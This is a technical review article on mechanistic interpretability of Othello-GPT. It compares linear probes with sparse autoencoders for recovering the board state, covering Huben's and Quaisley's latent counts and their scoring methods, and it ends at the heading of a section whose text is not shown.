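# Do sparse autoencoders recover the board state inside Othello-GPT?

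## Othello-GPT, its board representation and the question put to sparse autoencoders

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its only task is to predict which moves are legal next. The training data don't show the board, but simple classifiers can identify the contents of all 64 squares from the network's internal activations with more than 99% accuracy. This has made Othello-GPT a common test case in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and how. One of the field's main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns, without labels, to break activations down into a sum of a few directions. If this method finds the concepts a model uses, it should find the board in Othello-GPT. Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because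 they measure different things.

### The game

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Four discs fill the centre squares at the start, two of each colour on opposite diagonals, and Black moves first. A legal move places a disc on an empty square and flanks one or more of the opponent's discs, meaning that they lie in an unbroken line (row, column or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. Every flanked disc flips to the mover's colour. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins. Discs never leave the board, so a game has at most 60 moves.

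*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Othello-GPT, uses letters for rows and numbers for columns. Black starts on D4 and E5, and White on D5 and E4. If Black opens with C5, the white disc on D5 flips because it lies between C5 and the black disc on E5. White then has one disc, on E4, and three legal replies, C4, C6 and E6, each of which traps one black disc against E4. To list those replies from the text "C5" alone, one has to know where the discs are and what colour each one is.

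### The model

The transformer that Li and colleagues trained has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each. At every position in the move list it carries a vector of 512 numbers, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) gives the model's size as 25.3 million parameters. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The token vectors start out random, so the model has to learn even basic geometry, such as C4 lying below B4, from the games.

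Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 games between strong human players. The top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases for the model trained on random games, 5.17% for the model trained on human games, and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they also trained a model on 20 million games after removing every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the game tree. When tested on ordinary games, this model still made illegal predictions in only 0.02% of cases.

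Almost all later work uses the random-game version, and its results may not hold for the championship version. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found that the championship version can predict a move as legal after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. The random-game version also makes illegal moves. When Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 games by sampling from its predictions, 885 were legal from start to finish.

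### Reading the board with probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict some property from a model's activations. For Othello, a short program can generate the labels by replaying the moves. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which compute one weighted sum of the 512 activations per class and pick the largest, did badly. They misclassified at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, compared with about 27% for the same probes on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded at the time that the model represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

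Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, overturned the second half of that conclusion by changing the labels. The model predicts moves for Black and White alternately under the same rules, so legality depends on which discs belong to the player to move and which to the opponent. They therefore trained the probe to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player to move ("theirs" is now more usual than "yours"). The opening above shows how the two codings differ. D4 holds a black disc before and after the move, but its label changes from "mine" to "theirs" because the turn has passed to White. D5 flips from white to black and stays "theirs" throughout. To convert one coding to the other, a probe has to combine the state of the square with the colour of the player to move.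 A probe with a hidden layer can do this, but a linear probe, which computes only a weighted sum, cannot when the activations hold the two facts separately.

With the new labels, linear probes on the same model reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for black and white stayed near 75%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer version and got almost the same figures. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probe classifies correctly. Some papers number the layers from 1 to 8, but the table numbers them from 0 to 7, so layer 5 is the sixth layer.

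| Probe | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | 78.1 | 79.5 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| One hidden layer, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | 88.7 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Linear, mine/theirs/empty (Hazineh and colleagues) | 90.8 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
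| Linear, mine/theirs/empty (Cao and colleagues) | | | | | | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.4 |

The last row gives the most recent measurement, made on 1,000 held-out games. Accuracy was 0.9940, 0.9948 and 0.9943 at layers 5, 6 and 7, so the choice among these layers hardly matters for reading the board. An accuracy of 99.4% per square still leaves about one wrong square in every two or three boards, and Nanda and colleagues found that their probes lose accuracy towards the end of a game.

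Whether a square is empty is easier to compute than whose piece is on it. A square is empty if nobody has played on it, which can be read directly from the move list. Nanda and colleagues found that the "empty" direction of their probe points nearly opposite to what the first layer's attention heads write when a square has been played (average cosine similarity −0.862). A probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy right after those heads, before the rest of the first layer had run. Telling "mine" from "theirs" takes several more layers because it depends on every flip so far.

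The finding extends to other networks. Hazineh and colleagues could read the board linearly even from a single-layer model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of other designs and sizes, including T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello games. They report that all seven learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that needs no labels.

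### Whether the model uses what the probes read

A probe can detect information in the activations that does not affect the model's output. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations so that the probe decodes a different board, then check whether the predicted moves fit that board. They usually take the model's top N moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and count the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them.

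Li and colleagues changed one square of the represented board at a time by adjusting the activations, layer after layer, until the nonlinear probe's output matched the target state. Errors fell from 2.68 per position without intervention to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler method, adding a multiple of the linear probe's direction for the target state to the residual stream at each layer. Flipping a disc this way cut errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing one cut them from 2.73 to 0.02. This is fairly strong evidence that these directions affect the model's predictions.

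Hazineh and colleagues changed the board representation at a single layer and found that this steers the model's moves mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Changing it at the last two layers had no effect, although probes can read the board there as well as anywhere, presumably because the model has already used it by then. In their one-layer model, probes could also read the board, but changing it did not steer the moves. A high probe score may therefore not mean that a model uses the information the probe reads.

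The probe directions are also not cleanly separate. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin's project report on a retrained Othello-GPT, flipping the disc on A1 also flipped B2 in the board that the probe read, and the model then wrongly gave B4 a low probability. Baldwin could not tell whether the model itself entangles the two squares or the probe had exploited a correlation between them. Probe directions are therefore a good but perhaps inexact standard for comparison with sparse autoencoders. The report also describes a much cruder edit, which replaced the whole residual stream after one layer with a vector computed from the probe for an entirely different board. When the replacement came after a middle layer, the model's output still separated the new board's legal moves from its illegal ones.

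### One representation or several?

If the model stored the board twice, in unrelated directions, a sparse autoencoder might find the copy that the probes had missed. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested for this in an appendix. They trained a linear probe for each square at layer 5 on 50,000 games and got 99.4% accuracy on another 10,000. A three-class probe's prediction depends only on the differences between its class scores, so the probe uses only two directions per square. They deleted the part of the activations along those two directions and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, which they describe as random, and they conclude that the representation is unique.

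The drop is large, but the 33% figure is odd. It is chance accuracy for three equally common classes, but the classes in Othello are not equally common. Li and colleagues report that a probe that always answers "empty" is right about 53% of the time, and a retrained probe should at least match that. Perhaps the 33% is an average that weights the three classes equally, in which case it does mean chance. Even so, the test only covers linear copies at that one layer, and would have missed a second copy that takes a nonlinear probe to read.

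There is also the matter of how the 192 square states (64 squares times three) relate to one another. A linear probe treats them as 192 separate directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tried a probe that has to share structure between them. It learns one vector $r_s$ for each square $s$ and one vector $f_c$ for each state $c$ (empty, mine or theirs). A linear map turns the activation $h$ into a matrix $B(h)$, and the score for "square $s$ is in state $c$" is

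$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B(h)\, f_c .$$

The vector for "mine" is therefore the same on A1 as on H8. With 52 numbers per square and 2 per state, this probe has 56,582 parameters, against 98,304 for the linear one, and reaches 99% accuracy. Compression alone does not explain this result, because the linear probe's accuracy fell to 85% when Lee and colleagues reduced it to the same size with a truncated singular value decomposition, the standard method. Interventions through the new probe brought the errors close to zero, as they did for the linear one. When Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same training protocol for both probes, the tensor product probe scored 0.9920 and the linear probe 0.9937, so sharing vectors across squares slightly reduces accuracy.

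The square vectors also reproduce some of the board's geometry. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors are its actual neighbours on the board. The distance in rows and columns between two squares explains 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors are, compared with only 24% when the same probe is trained on artificial activations built from random directions. Lee and colleagues show that the 192 directions can be described more compactly, but they do not claim that the model itself stores the board in this form. A method that searches for compact descriptions could in principle find parts of this structure, and Lee and colleagues raise the possibility that some sparse autoencoder latents correspond to such parts.

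### What a sparse autoencoder does

A probe needs someone to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder gets only the activations. Its working assumption is that each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions out of a large stock, and that these directions correspond to things a person could name. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, give the standard version. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of latent activations $f(x)$, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from that list:

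$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, so each latent is either off or positively active. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, and together the columns form the dictionary. The terms $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. There are usually far more latents than dimensions: Cao and colleagues use 8,192 latents for the 512 dimensions of Othello-GPT, an expansion factor of 16. Training minimises the average over many activations of

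$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second sums the latent activations, so it penalizes having many latents active or having them strongly active, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The columns of $W_d$ must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the latent activations and lengthening the columns to match. Neither term includes any information about squares, discs or moves, so if a latent for "D5 is mine" appears, it is because that latent helps reconstruct Othello-GPT's activations at a low penalty.

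Two numbers describe how well a trained autoencoder has done its own job. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, and lower means sparser. It varies enormously: the eight designs that Cao and colleagues compared, each at its own default settings, ran from 32.5 to 1,808. Loss recovered measures how much of the model's skill survives when the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ takes the place of the real activation:

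$$\frac{H_{\mathrm{SAE}} - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{clean}} - H_0} .$$

Here $H_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace them. If the three were 2.0, 2.2 and 6.0, the loss recovered would be 3.8/4.0, or 0.95. Both numbers can be excellent even when no latent in the dictionary is related to a square.

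### Scoring a latent against a square

We can test whether a latent tracks a square by treating the latent as a detector and comparing its activations with the true board. Suppose D5 is mine in four of ten positions, and a latent has activations 5, 3, 0 and 0 on those four and 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on the other six. Any activation above zero counts as a detection.

- There are three alarms and two of them are right, so precision is 2/3, or 0.67.
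- The latent catches two of the four true cases, so recall is 2/4, or 0.50.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50), or 0.57.

Plain accuracy would be 70%, but a latent that never fires would score 60%. That latent would have an F1 of zero, so F1 suits events that are absent most of the time.

All three measures depend on the alarm threshold. If only activations above 2 count, the false alarm disappears, precision rises to 1.00, and F1 rises to 0.67. Karvonen and colleagues therefore try thresholds from zero up to 90% of a latent's maximum activation and keep the best result. AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn true case has a higher activation than a randomly drawn false one, with ties counting half. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The activations of 5 and 3 each exceed all six false cases, which contributes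 12. Each of the two zeros is lower than one false case and ties with the other five, which contributes 5 in total. The AUROC is therefore 17/24, or 0.71, where chance is 0.5. Because sparse latents are off most of the time, many pairs are ties, and a very precise latent that fires on only a small fraction of the true cases will have an AUROC not far above chance.

A latent that fires only when, for example, D5 is mine and two particular neighbours are theirs scores differently depending on the measure. D5 is always mine when it fires, so its precision is perfect, but it misses most of the cases in which D5 is mine, so its F1 and AUROC are poor. Huben and colleagues' 2024 count of only 9 board features out of 180 and the two scores that Karvonen and colleagues call coverage and board reconstruction differ largely in how they treat such latents.

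### Why this is a test, and what it cannot settle

Nobody has a list of the concepts that an ordinary language model represents, so researchers judge a dictionary by proxies such as L0 and loss recovered, or by looking at what makes latents fire and deciding whether it seems meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues turned to board games for this reason. They define a board state property as a function from boards to yes or no, such as "there is a black disc on D5", which a program can evaluate on any position. For Othello-GPT, the probes also give evidence, which most toy problems with known answers lack, that a network nobody designed by hand has learned these properties and relies on them, so an autoencoder that misses them has missed part of what the network represents.

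The 192 square states are not necessarily what an autoencoder should return. Karvonen and colleagues concede that their scores are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions, which had already misled earlier work with probes. For some months the best available evidence suggested that Othello-GPT had no linear board representation, because the probes labelled pieces as black or white. Nanda and colleagues later warned against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. The labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty" fit far better, but people chose those too.

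Othello-GPT also represents which discs were just flipped and whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe for whether the latest move had flipped a given disc, and its F1 reached 97%. Subtracting that direction changed the predicted moves and cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. Baldwin found a direction for whose turn it is with more than 99% accuracy, and adding it early in the network made the model recompute much of the board. The model may not need the board for every prediction. From about move 30 onwards, Nanda and colleagues could sometimes read the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more frequent as the game went on. Editing the board still worked in that phase (errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11), so the model was still using the board, probably alongside simpler shortcuts.

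The probes establish that the board is in the activations and that the model's predictions depend on it. They do not establish whether the model's computation is best divided up square by square. A sparse autoencoder with latents for flipped discs, for whose turn it is, or for patterns that make one particular move legal would score badly against single squares but might still describe the model well. A low score can therefore mean either that the method failed or that single squares were the wrong units to score it against.

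## Testing single latents as detectors of single squares

The simplest way to look for the board in a dictionary is to check whether each square state has a single latent that detects it well. Robert Huben ran this test in 2024 and found good detectors for only 9 of 180 square states. In later runs he found good detectors for 33, and another researcher reached 45 with a different training method.

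### A first look in December 2023

A few months earlier, two MIT students, Girit and Rezaei (2023), had trained sparse autoencoders on Li and colleagues' random-game Othello-GPT for *Studying the benefits and limitations of sparse auto-encoders for compositional reasoning tasks*. They suspected that the method worked well on small language models because those models rely on cues that are easy to separate, such as whether a text is in Arabic. They expected Othello-GPT's computation to be harder to split into sparse parts because it combines information about many moves over several layers.

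Girit and Rezaei trained dictionaries of 8,192 and 32,768 latents on layers 0 to 4, with the settings that other researchers had used for Pythia-70m, a small language model, and compared the reconstruction errors. With the smaller dictionary, the mean squared error at layer 4 was 0.744 for Othello-GPT and 0.148 for Pythia. With the larger dictionary and a sparsity penalty three times as strong, the errors were 2.601 and 0.222. The smaller dictionary with the stronger penalty had an error of 3.057 at layer 4, so the penalty caused the increase and the extra latents reduced it slightly. Girit and Rezaei concluded that sparsity worsens reconstruction more in a task that requires compositional reasoning. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because raw squared error also depends on the size of a model's activations, and they did not divide it by the activations' variance.

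They then looked at which boards activated individual latents, but could not interpret most of the latents. They hypothesized that a latent responds to the location of the last move, but most latents fired after moves all over the board. They also hypothesized that a latent responds to the location of the next move, and estimated that hundreds of latents fired only when the next move fell in one or two small regions. The clearest case was latent 15 in a dictionary of 4,096. On 90% of the boards where its activation exceeded 0.001, the next move was in one cluster of squares near the bottom edge that included F4 and G4.

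Girit and Rezaei thought that good strategy might make such moves predictable, but the model was trained on random games, which have no strategy. If their test games were random too, 90% is surprisingly high, though the latent may have fired mostly late in the game, when few other legal moves were left. Both hypotheses were about moves, and Girit and Rezaei did not compare the latents with what was on each square, so their study could not show whether the dictionaries represented the board state.

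### How Huben scored the latents

In March 2024 Huben, who posts as Robert_AIZI, published the report *Sparse Autoencoders Find Only 9/180 Board State Features in OthelloGPT*. He is its only author, but later papers credit it differently. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) call him Aizi in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, and Cao and colleagues add the four co-authors of an earlier paper he wrote on sparse autoencoders.

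Huben trained his own Othello-GPT. It is the same size as Li and colleagues' model, but he trained it on 640,000 games instead of 20 million. Of its predicted moves, 5% were illegal, compared with 0.01% for theirs. He then trained linear probes on the residual stream after layer 6, leaving out the first and last few moves of each game. The probes misclassified 10% of squares, compared with 0.5% for the best probes of Hazineh and colleagues.

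The sparse autoencoder took its input from the same layer and the same part of each game. It had 1,024 latents, an expansion factor of 2, and the standard L1 penalty on latent activations. Its weights were tied, so one matrix served as both encoder and decoder, and it had no decoder bias. Huben tried a range of penalty strengths and kept the one with the lowest sum of unexplained variance and average number of active latents. After four passes over 100,000 games, about 122 latents (12%) were active on an average input, and the reconstruction left 17% of the variance unexplained.

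He counted a latent as a good detector of a square state if its AUROC was above 0.9. To score the probes in the same way, he reduced their three outputs for each square to one number per state. For "D5 is mine", this was the score for "mine" minus the average of the scores for "theirs" and "empty". The probes, which were trained with labels on the same model, passed 0.9 on 180 of the 192 square states, and these are the 180 in the title. The other 12 belong to the four centre squares. Four of those 12 could not have passed, because a centre square is never empty.

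For a latent that never fires by mistake, the standard is easy to translate. Suppose that it fires on a fraction $r$ of the boards where the state holds. Those boards rank above every board where the state does not hold, and the remaining fraction $1 - r$ ties with them at zero, so

$$\text{AUROC} = r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - r) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + r).$$

To reach 0.9, such a latent has to fire on 80% of the true cases. The probes have an advantage because their score is an unclipped weighted sum, which almost never produces ties, whereas ReLU sets a latent's activation to exactly zero on most boards. This difference, rather than the directions themselves, could explain part of the gap between probes and latents.

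### Nine latents for empty squares

Nine latents passed, and all nine detected that a square was empty. The best latents for occupied squares reached 0.86 at a corner and 0.83 away from the corners.

Huben pointed out that these are the easy cases, since the move list alone shows which squares are empty. Corners are also easy because a disc there can never flip, so whose it is depends only on whether it was played an odd or even number of turns ago. No latent in this dictionary passed for a square state that requires tracking flips, which is the part of the board representation that makes Othello-GPT interesting.

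To check whether the nine were an accident of one run, Huben trained the autoencoder ten times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the training data. Good detectors kept appearing for the same parts of the board, mainly the inner ring (the 12 squares around the centre) and the corners. Some latents for the owner of a corner disc also passed 0.9, but no latent did so for an occupied square anywhere else. Huben suggested that the inner ring might be more prominent in the data or in the residual stream because play starts there, but didn't test either idea.

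He also looked for the latent with the highest cosine similarity to each of the 192 probe directions, and described the best matches as fairly close but not perfect. He argued that the mismatch was not a concern, because a similarity of 0.6 is enough for a latent to be a nearly perfect classifier. That is also far above chance, since the best match among 1,024 random directions in 512 dimensions would be only about 0.14. But Huben also found several latents that pointed roughly the same way as a probe and were still bad detectors, including one that responded to a whole line of five discs. The dictionary's directions were thus clearly related to the board, but few latents corresponded to a single square.

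### Objections to the setup

Several researchers who commented on the report had trained sparse autoencoders on Othello-GPT themselves. They questioned almost every choice in the setup, and Huben answered some of the objections with new runs.

Huben's model made illegal predictions 5% of the time, so it may have represented the board badly, and an autoencoder can't recover information that the model doesn't represent. Huben was unsure how much this mattered. He thought a better model might have less ambiguous features, which would be easier to find. But the probes had found the board in his model, and he considered it worth knowing if sparse autoencoders could not match them. He also asked whether large language models would qualify if the method only worked on sufficiently trained models.

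A separate team had trained autoencoders on the original model of Li and colleagues, also at layer 6, with various expansion factors and penalty strengths, and reported "extremely similar results" in a comment. This is a weak replication, because the team gave no count and had not written up the work. It is still the best evidence on whether the low number was simply due to Huben's undertrained model, and it makes that explanation unlikely.

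Joseph Bloom, who had also trained autoencoders on Othello-GPT, worried that tied weights and the missing decoder bias had made the dictionary worse. There is good reason to think tying could do harm. When the directions of two latents overlap, each latent picks up some of the other's signal. An encoder with its own weights can learn to subtract that interference, but a tied encoder has to use the decoder's directions. Huben trained new autoencoders with untied weights and found a small improvement, mainly at layers 2 to 4. The new autoencoders still had no good detectors for the middle ring, the 20 squares between the inner ring and the edge of the board.

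The choice of layer mattered much more. When Huben trained autoencoders on earlier layers, he got the best results at layers 2 and 3, with up to 30 good detectors at layer 3. All but one detected squares in the inner ring or on the edge of the board. Another commenter, who was training dictionaries of 512 to 1,024 latents on Li and colleagues' model, had also found more latents for single squares in the middle layers than in the later ones, including some for squares outside the inner ring.

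Probes work at least as well in the later layers, although the edits by Hazineh and colleagues steered the model's moves mainly in the middle layers. By the last layers the model mostly needs to represent which moves are legal, so the board may take up a smaller part of the activation there. A probe can read a weak signal by giving it a large weight, but representing that signal does little to reduce a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error. This would explain why the two methods work best at different depths, though nobody in the discussion tested it.

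**Training length and dictionary size.** One commenter thought the autoencoders were substantially undertrained and suggested 10 or 100 times more data. Huben's own results gave this some support. His final run, with four passes over the data, achieved a better combination of sparsity and reconstruction error than the one-pass runs he had used to choose the penalty. He planned to train on more data and on the model of Li and colleagues, but the follow-up results he posted covered only earlier layers and untied weights. Another suggestion was a much larger dictionary, but the team that worked on the original model had varied the expansion factor without changing the result, at least at layer 6.

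**Sparsity and reconstruction quality.** Bloom suspected that 122 active latents were too many, and asked how well the model predicted moves when the reconstruction replaced its real activations. Huben answered that a perfect dictionary of square states would have 64 latents active on every board, one for each square, plus others for whatever else the model represents. He had therefore accepted 122. He had not tested the model's predictions, so we don't know whether the 17% of the variance that the reconstruction missed included board information that the model needs.

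### From 9 to 33

Huben revised the headline number to 33 of 180 in a note at the top of his report. The increase from 9 came from using earlier layers and untied weights, with the same type of penalty and the same 0.9 standard. Most of the increase is therefore due to the change of layer.

The new number is slightly too high as a count of square states, because Huben counted latents, and two latents can detect the same square state. Andrew Quaisley, who later reran the experiment with Huben's code and help, noticed this. His baseline had 35 good latents, which covered only 29 different square states. If Huben's dictionary had a similar share of duplicates, its 33 latents covered about 27.

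Huben also softened his conclusions after Bloom objected that the report claimed too much. Bloom argued that nobody understood Othello-GPT well enough to say that the autoencoders had failed, since the model might not use single squares as its basic units. Huben agreed that researchers don't get to choose a model's concepts, but he thought this made the result interesting. He wanted to show by example that a model can contain one set of concepts that people understand and another that they don't, and that an autoencoder can find many interpretable latents while missing the first set. A low count supports this narrower claim, provided that single latents are what one needs to find.

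### Changing how sparsity is enforced

The standard penalty was another possible cause, because it shrinks all latent activations, including those that should be large. Quaisley (2024), in *Research Report: Alternative sparsity methods for sparse autoencoders with OthelloGPT*, tried five other ways to make activations sparse. He used Huben's model at layer 3, with untied weights and biases in both the encoder and the decoder, and trained for four passes over 100,000 games. He then counted the square states for which at least one latent had an AUROC above 0.9.

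His version of the standard method found 29, while an autoencoder trained with no sparsity penalty found only one. Sparse training therefore greatly helps produce latents for single squares, though most of the 180 are still missing.

In the formulas below, $x$ is the list of $n$ latent activations on one input, none of them negative.

**Smoothed L0.** The quantity one would like to minimise is the number of active latents, but this number changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. Quaisley replaced the jump from 0 to 1 by a smooth curve:

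$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\!\left(m\left(x_i - \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right)\right), \qquad m = \frac{2}{\delta}\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon} - 1\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A latent with activation 0 contributes $\epsilon$ to the sum, one with activation $\delta$ contributes $1 - \epsilon$, and beyond that point a larger activation costs almost nothing extra. With $\delta = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the best autoencoder found 38 square states.

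**"Freshman's dream" loss.** The name comes from the false rule that $(a+b)^p$ equals $a^p + b^p$. For non-negative numbers and $p$ above 1, the two sides are equal only if at most one of the numbers is above zero, so their ratio can serve as a measure of sparsity:

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^p}{\sum_i x_i^p}.$$

Quaisley used $p = 2$, so when $k$ latents are active with equal strength, the penalty is $k/n$ regardless of that strength. A reader pointed out that this version is equivalent to a known penalty called Hoyer-Square, and Quaisley agreed. This version did worst, with 21 square states.

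**Without-top-k loss.** This penalty ignores the $k$ largest activations and applies only to the rest. If $\hat{x}$ is a copy of $x$ with everything except the $k$ largest entries set to zero, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_p .$$

The best result, with $p = 1$, was 28 square states, about the same as the standard penalty.

**Leaky top-k.** The other two methods have no penalty. They change the activations directly before the decoder uses them. Let $b$ be the $k$-th largest activation. Leaky top-k leaves every activation of at least $b$ as it is and shrinks the others:

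$$T(x)_i = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } x_i \ge b, \\ \dfrac{\epsilon}{b}\,x_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The smaller activations all end up below $\epsilon$. With $k = 70$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, this method found 45 square states, the most in either report. With $\epsilon = 0$, which is the ordinary top-k method used on language models, the best autoencoder found 34. About 15% of its latents were dead (they never fired), while the leaky versions had no dead latents. A researcher who co-wrote a paper on top-k autoencoders commented that a different initialisation should prevent dead latents at this scale. Quaisley had not known about that initialisation, so ordinary top-k may be able to find more than 34.

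**Dimension reduction.** This method works like leaky top-k but chooses how many activations to keep separately for each input. It repeatedly discards the activations that are small compared with those still left. With $k$ left, in the simplest version, the limit is their sum multiplied by

$$\frac{p}{k - 1 + p},$$

or roughly $p$ times their average. Take $p = 0.49$, a value that Quaisley tried, and the activations 60, 50, 40, 30, 9 and 8. The first limit is 17.6, which removes 9 and 8. The next is 25.3, which removes nothing, so four activations remain. For 60, 50, 15, 14, 14 and 12, the same rule ends with only 60 and 50. The discarded activations are shrunken, as in leaky top-k, and not set to zero.

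Training was unstable with a constant $p$. If the activations became a little too sparse, they kept getting sparser, and if they were not sparse enough, they kept getting denser. The best run with a constant $p$ found 29 square states. A version that made $p$ smaller when fewer activations were left found 43.

| Method | Square states found, of 180 | Share of latents active | Variance unexplained |
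|---|---|---|---|
| No sparsity penalty | 1 | | |
| Standard L1 penalty | 29 | | |
| Smoothed L0 | 38 | 32.6% (above 1.0) | 7.9% |
| Freshman's dream | 21 | 25.7% (above 0) | 7.7% |
| Without-top-k | 28 | 12.1% (above 0) | 12.3% |
| Ordinary top-k | 34 | 85 latents kept | 13.2% |
| Leaky top-k | 45 | 70 latents kept in full | 13.2% |
| Dimension reduction | 43 | 3.8% (above 0.01) | 18.5% |

The shares in the third column are not strictly comparable, because Quaisley used different cut-offs for different methods. Even so, a dictionary's sparsity has no obvious link to how many square states it finds. Dimension reduction and smoothed L0 found similar numbers, 43 and 38, although one left only a few percent of latents noticeably active and the other about a third.

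Quaisley, with good reason, did not regard the ranking as strong evidence that any method should replace the standard penalty. For each new method he trained at least one batch of autoencoders, usually 8 to 16, discarded those with poor sparsity or reconstruction, and reported the best of the rest. For the standard penalty he used the strength that Huben had chosen earlier for a tied autoencoder at layer 6. A search of the same size might have raised the standard penalty's 29 as well. He also didn't repeat the best settings with other random seeds, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between, say, 38 and 45 is luck.

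The leaky methods may also benefit from the way AUROC treats ties. An ordinary top-k latent is exactly zero on every board where it is not among the k largest, so those boards all tie. A leaky latent keeps a small positive value on many of them, and AUROC depends only on the order of the values, not their size. A latent that is slightly more active on boards where D5 is mine would therefore score higher even if the values were negligible. Some of the increase from 34 to 45 could come from this scoring effect, and setting the small values to zero before scoring would show whether it does.

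### What the count can detect, and how much depends on 0.9

Even the best of these dictionaries had no good single detector for 135 of the 180 square states. This is fairly strong evidence that sparse autoencoders of this size, trained in these ways, do not usually give each square state its own latent. But all the published counts come from Huben's weaker model, and Quaisley listed work on the model of Li and colleagues as a necessary next step.

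The test misses any square state that is represented jointly by several latents. Suppose that one latent fires on half of the boards where D5 is mine, another fires on the other half, and neither ever fires by mistake. Together they identify the state perfectly, but each has an AUROC of only 0.75, so the count for D5 is zero. Bloom expected sparse training to produce this kind of split and proposed testing combinations of latents. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a post about the work of Karvonen and colleagues, presents their board reconstruction score as an alternative to Huben's search for single latents. Cao and colleagues cite Huben's report as one of several works showing that sparse autoencoders recover board states, though he concluded nearly the opposite.

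The 0.9 standard is also partly arbitrary, as both Huben and Quaisley acknowledge. By the formula above, a latent that never fires by mistake scores 0.86 if it catches 72% of the true cases and 0.83 if it catches about 66%. Huben's best latents for occupied squares had these scores, which are just below 0.9 but above 0.8. The result of "9 of 180" therefore doesn't show that the other 171 square states left no trace in single latents.

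Du and colleagues used a much looser standard, an AUROC above 0.7, which a latent with no false alarms can reach by detecting 40% of the true cases. They trained their own Othello-GPT and ten autoencoders with different seeds, took the 50 best passing latents for each seed, and tallied which squares those latents detected in each layer. These were mostly corners and edges in layer 1, and mostly central squares and edges in layers 2 and 4. This looks much like Huben's result at layer 3, where nearly all the good detectors were for squares in the inner ring or on the edge, so the preference for certain squares does not seem to depend on the 0.9 cutoff.

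Du and colleagues suggest that the central latents may track the frequent flips in the middle of the board. But they combined "empty", "mine" and "theirs" in one tally, and the inner-ring detectors in Huben's dictionary were for empty squares, which flips do not affect. They also conclude that sparse autoencoders give a clearer picture of the board than linear probes do. However, their probe maps count the model's own neurons whose cosine similarity with the probe for "mine" is above 0.2. That count is not comparable to how well a latent detects a square, so the maps do not show which method reads the board better.

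A latent can also have a high AUROC without high precision when the state it detects is rare. Suppose a square is mine on 10% of boards, and a latent fires with equal strength on 90% of those boards and on 10% of the others. Its AUROC is 0.9, but the square is not mine on half of the boards where it fires. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* describes Huben's 33 latents as having high precision and high recall, but a latent can meet his standard without high precision.

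## Rebuilding the whole board from many latents

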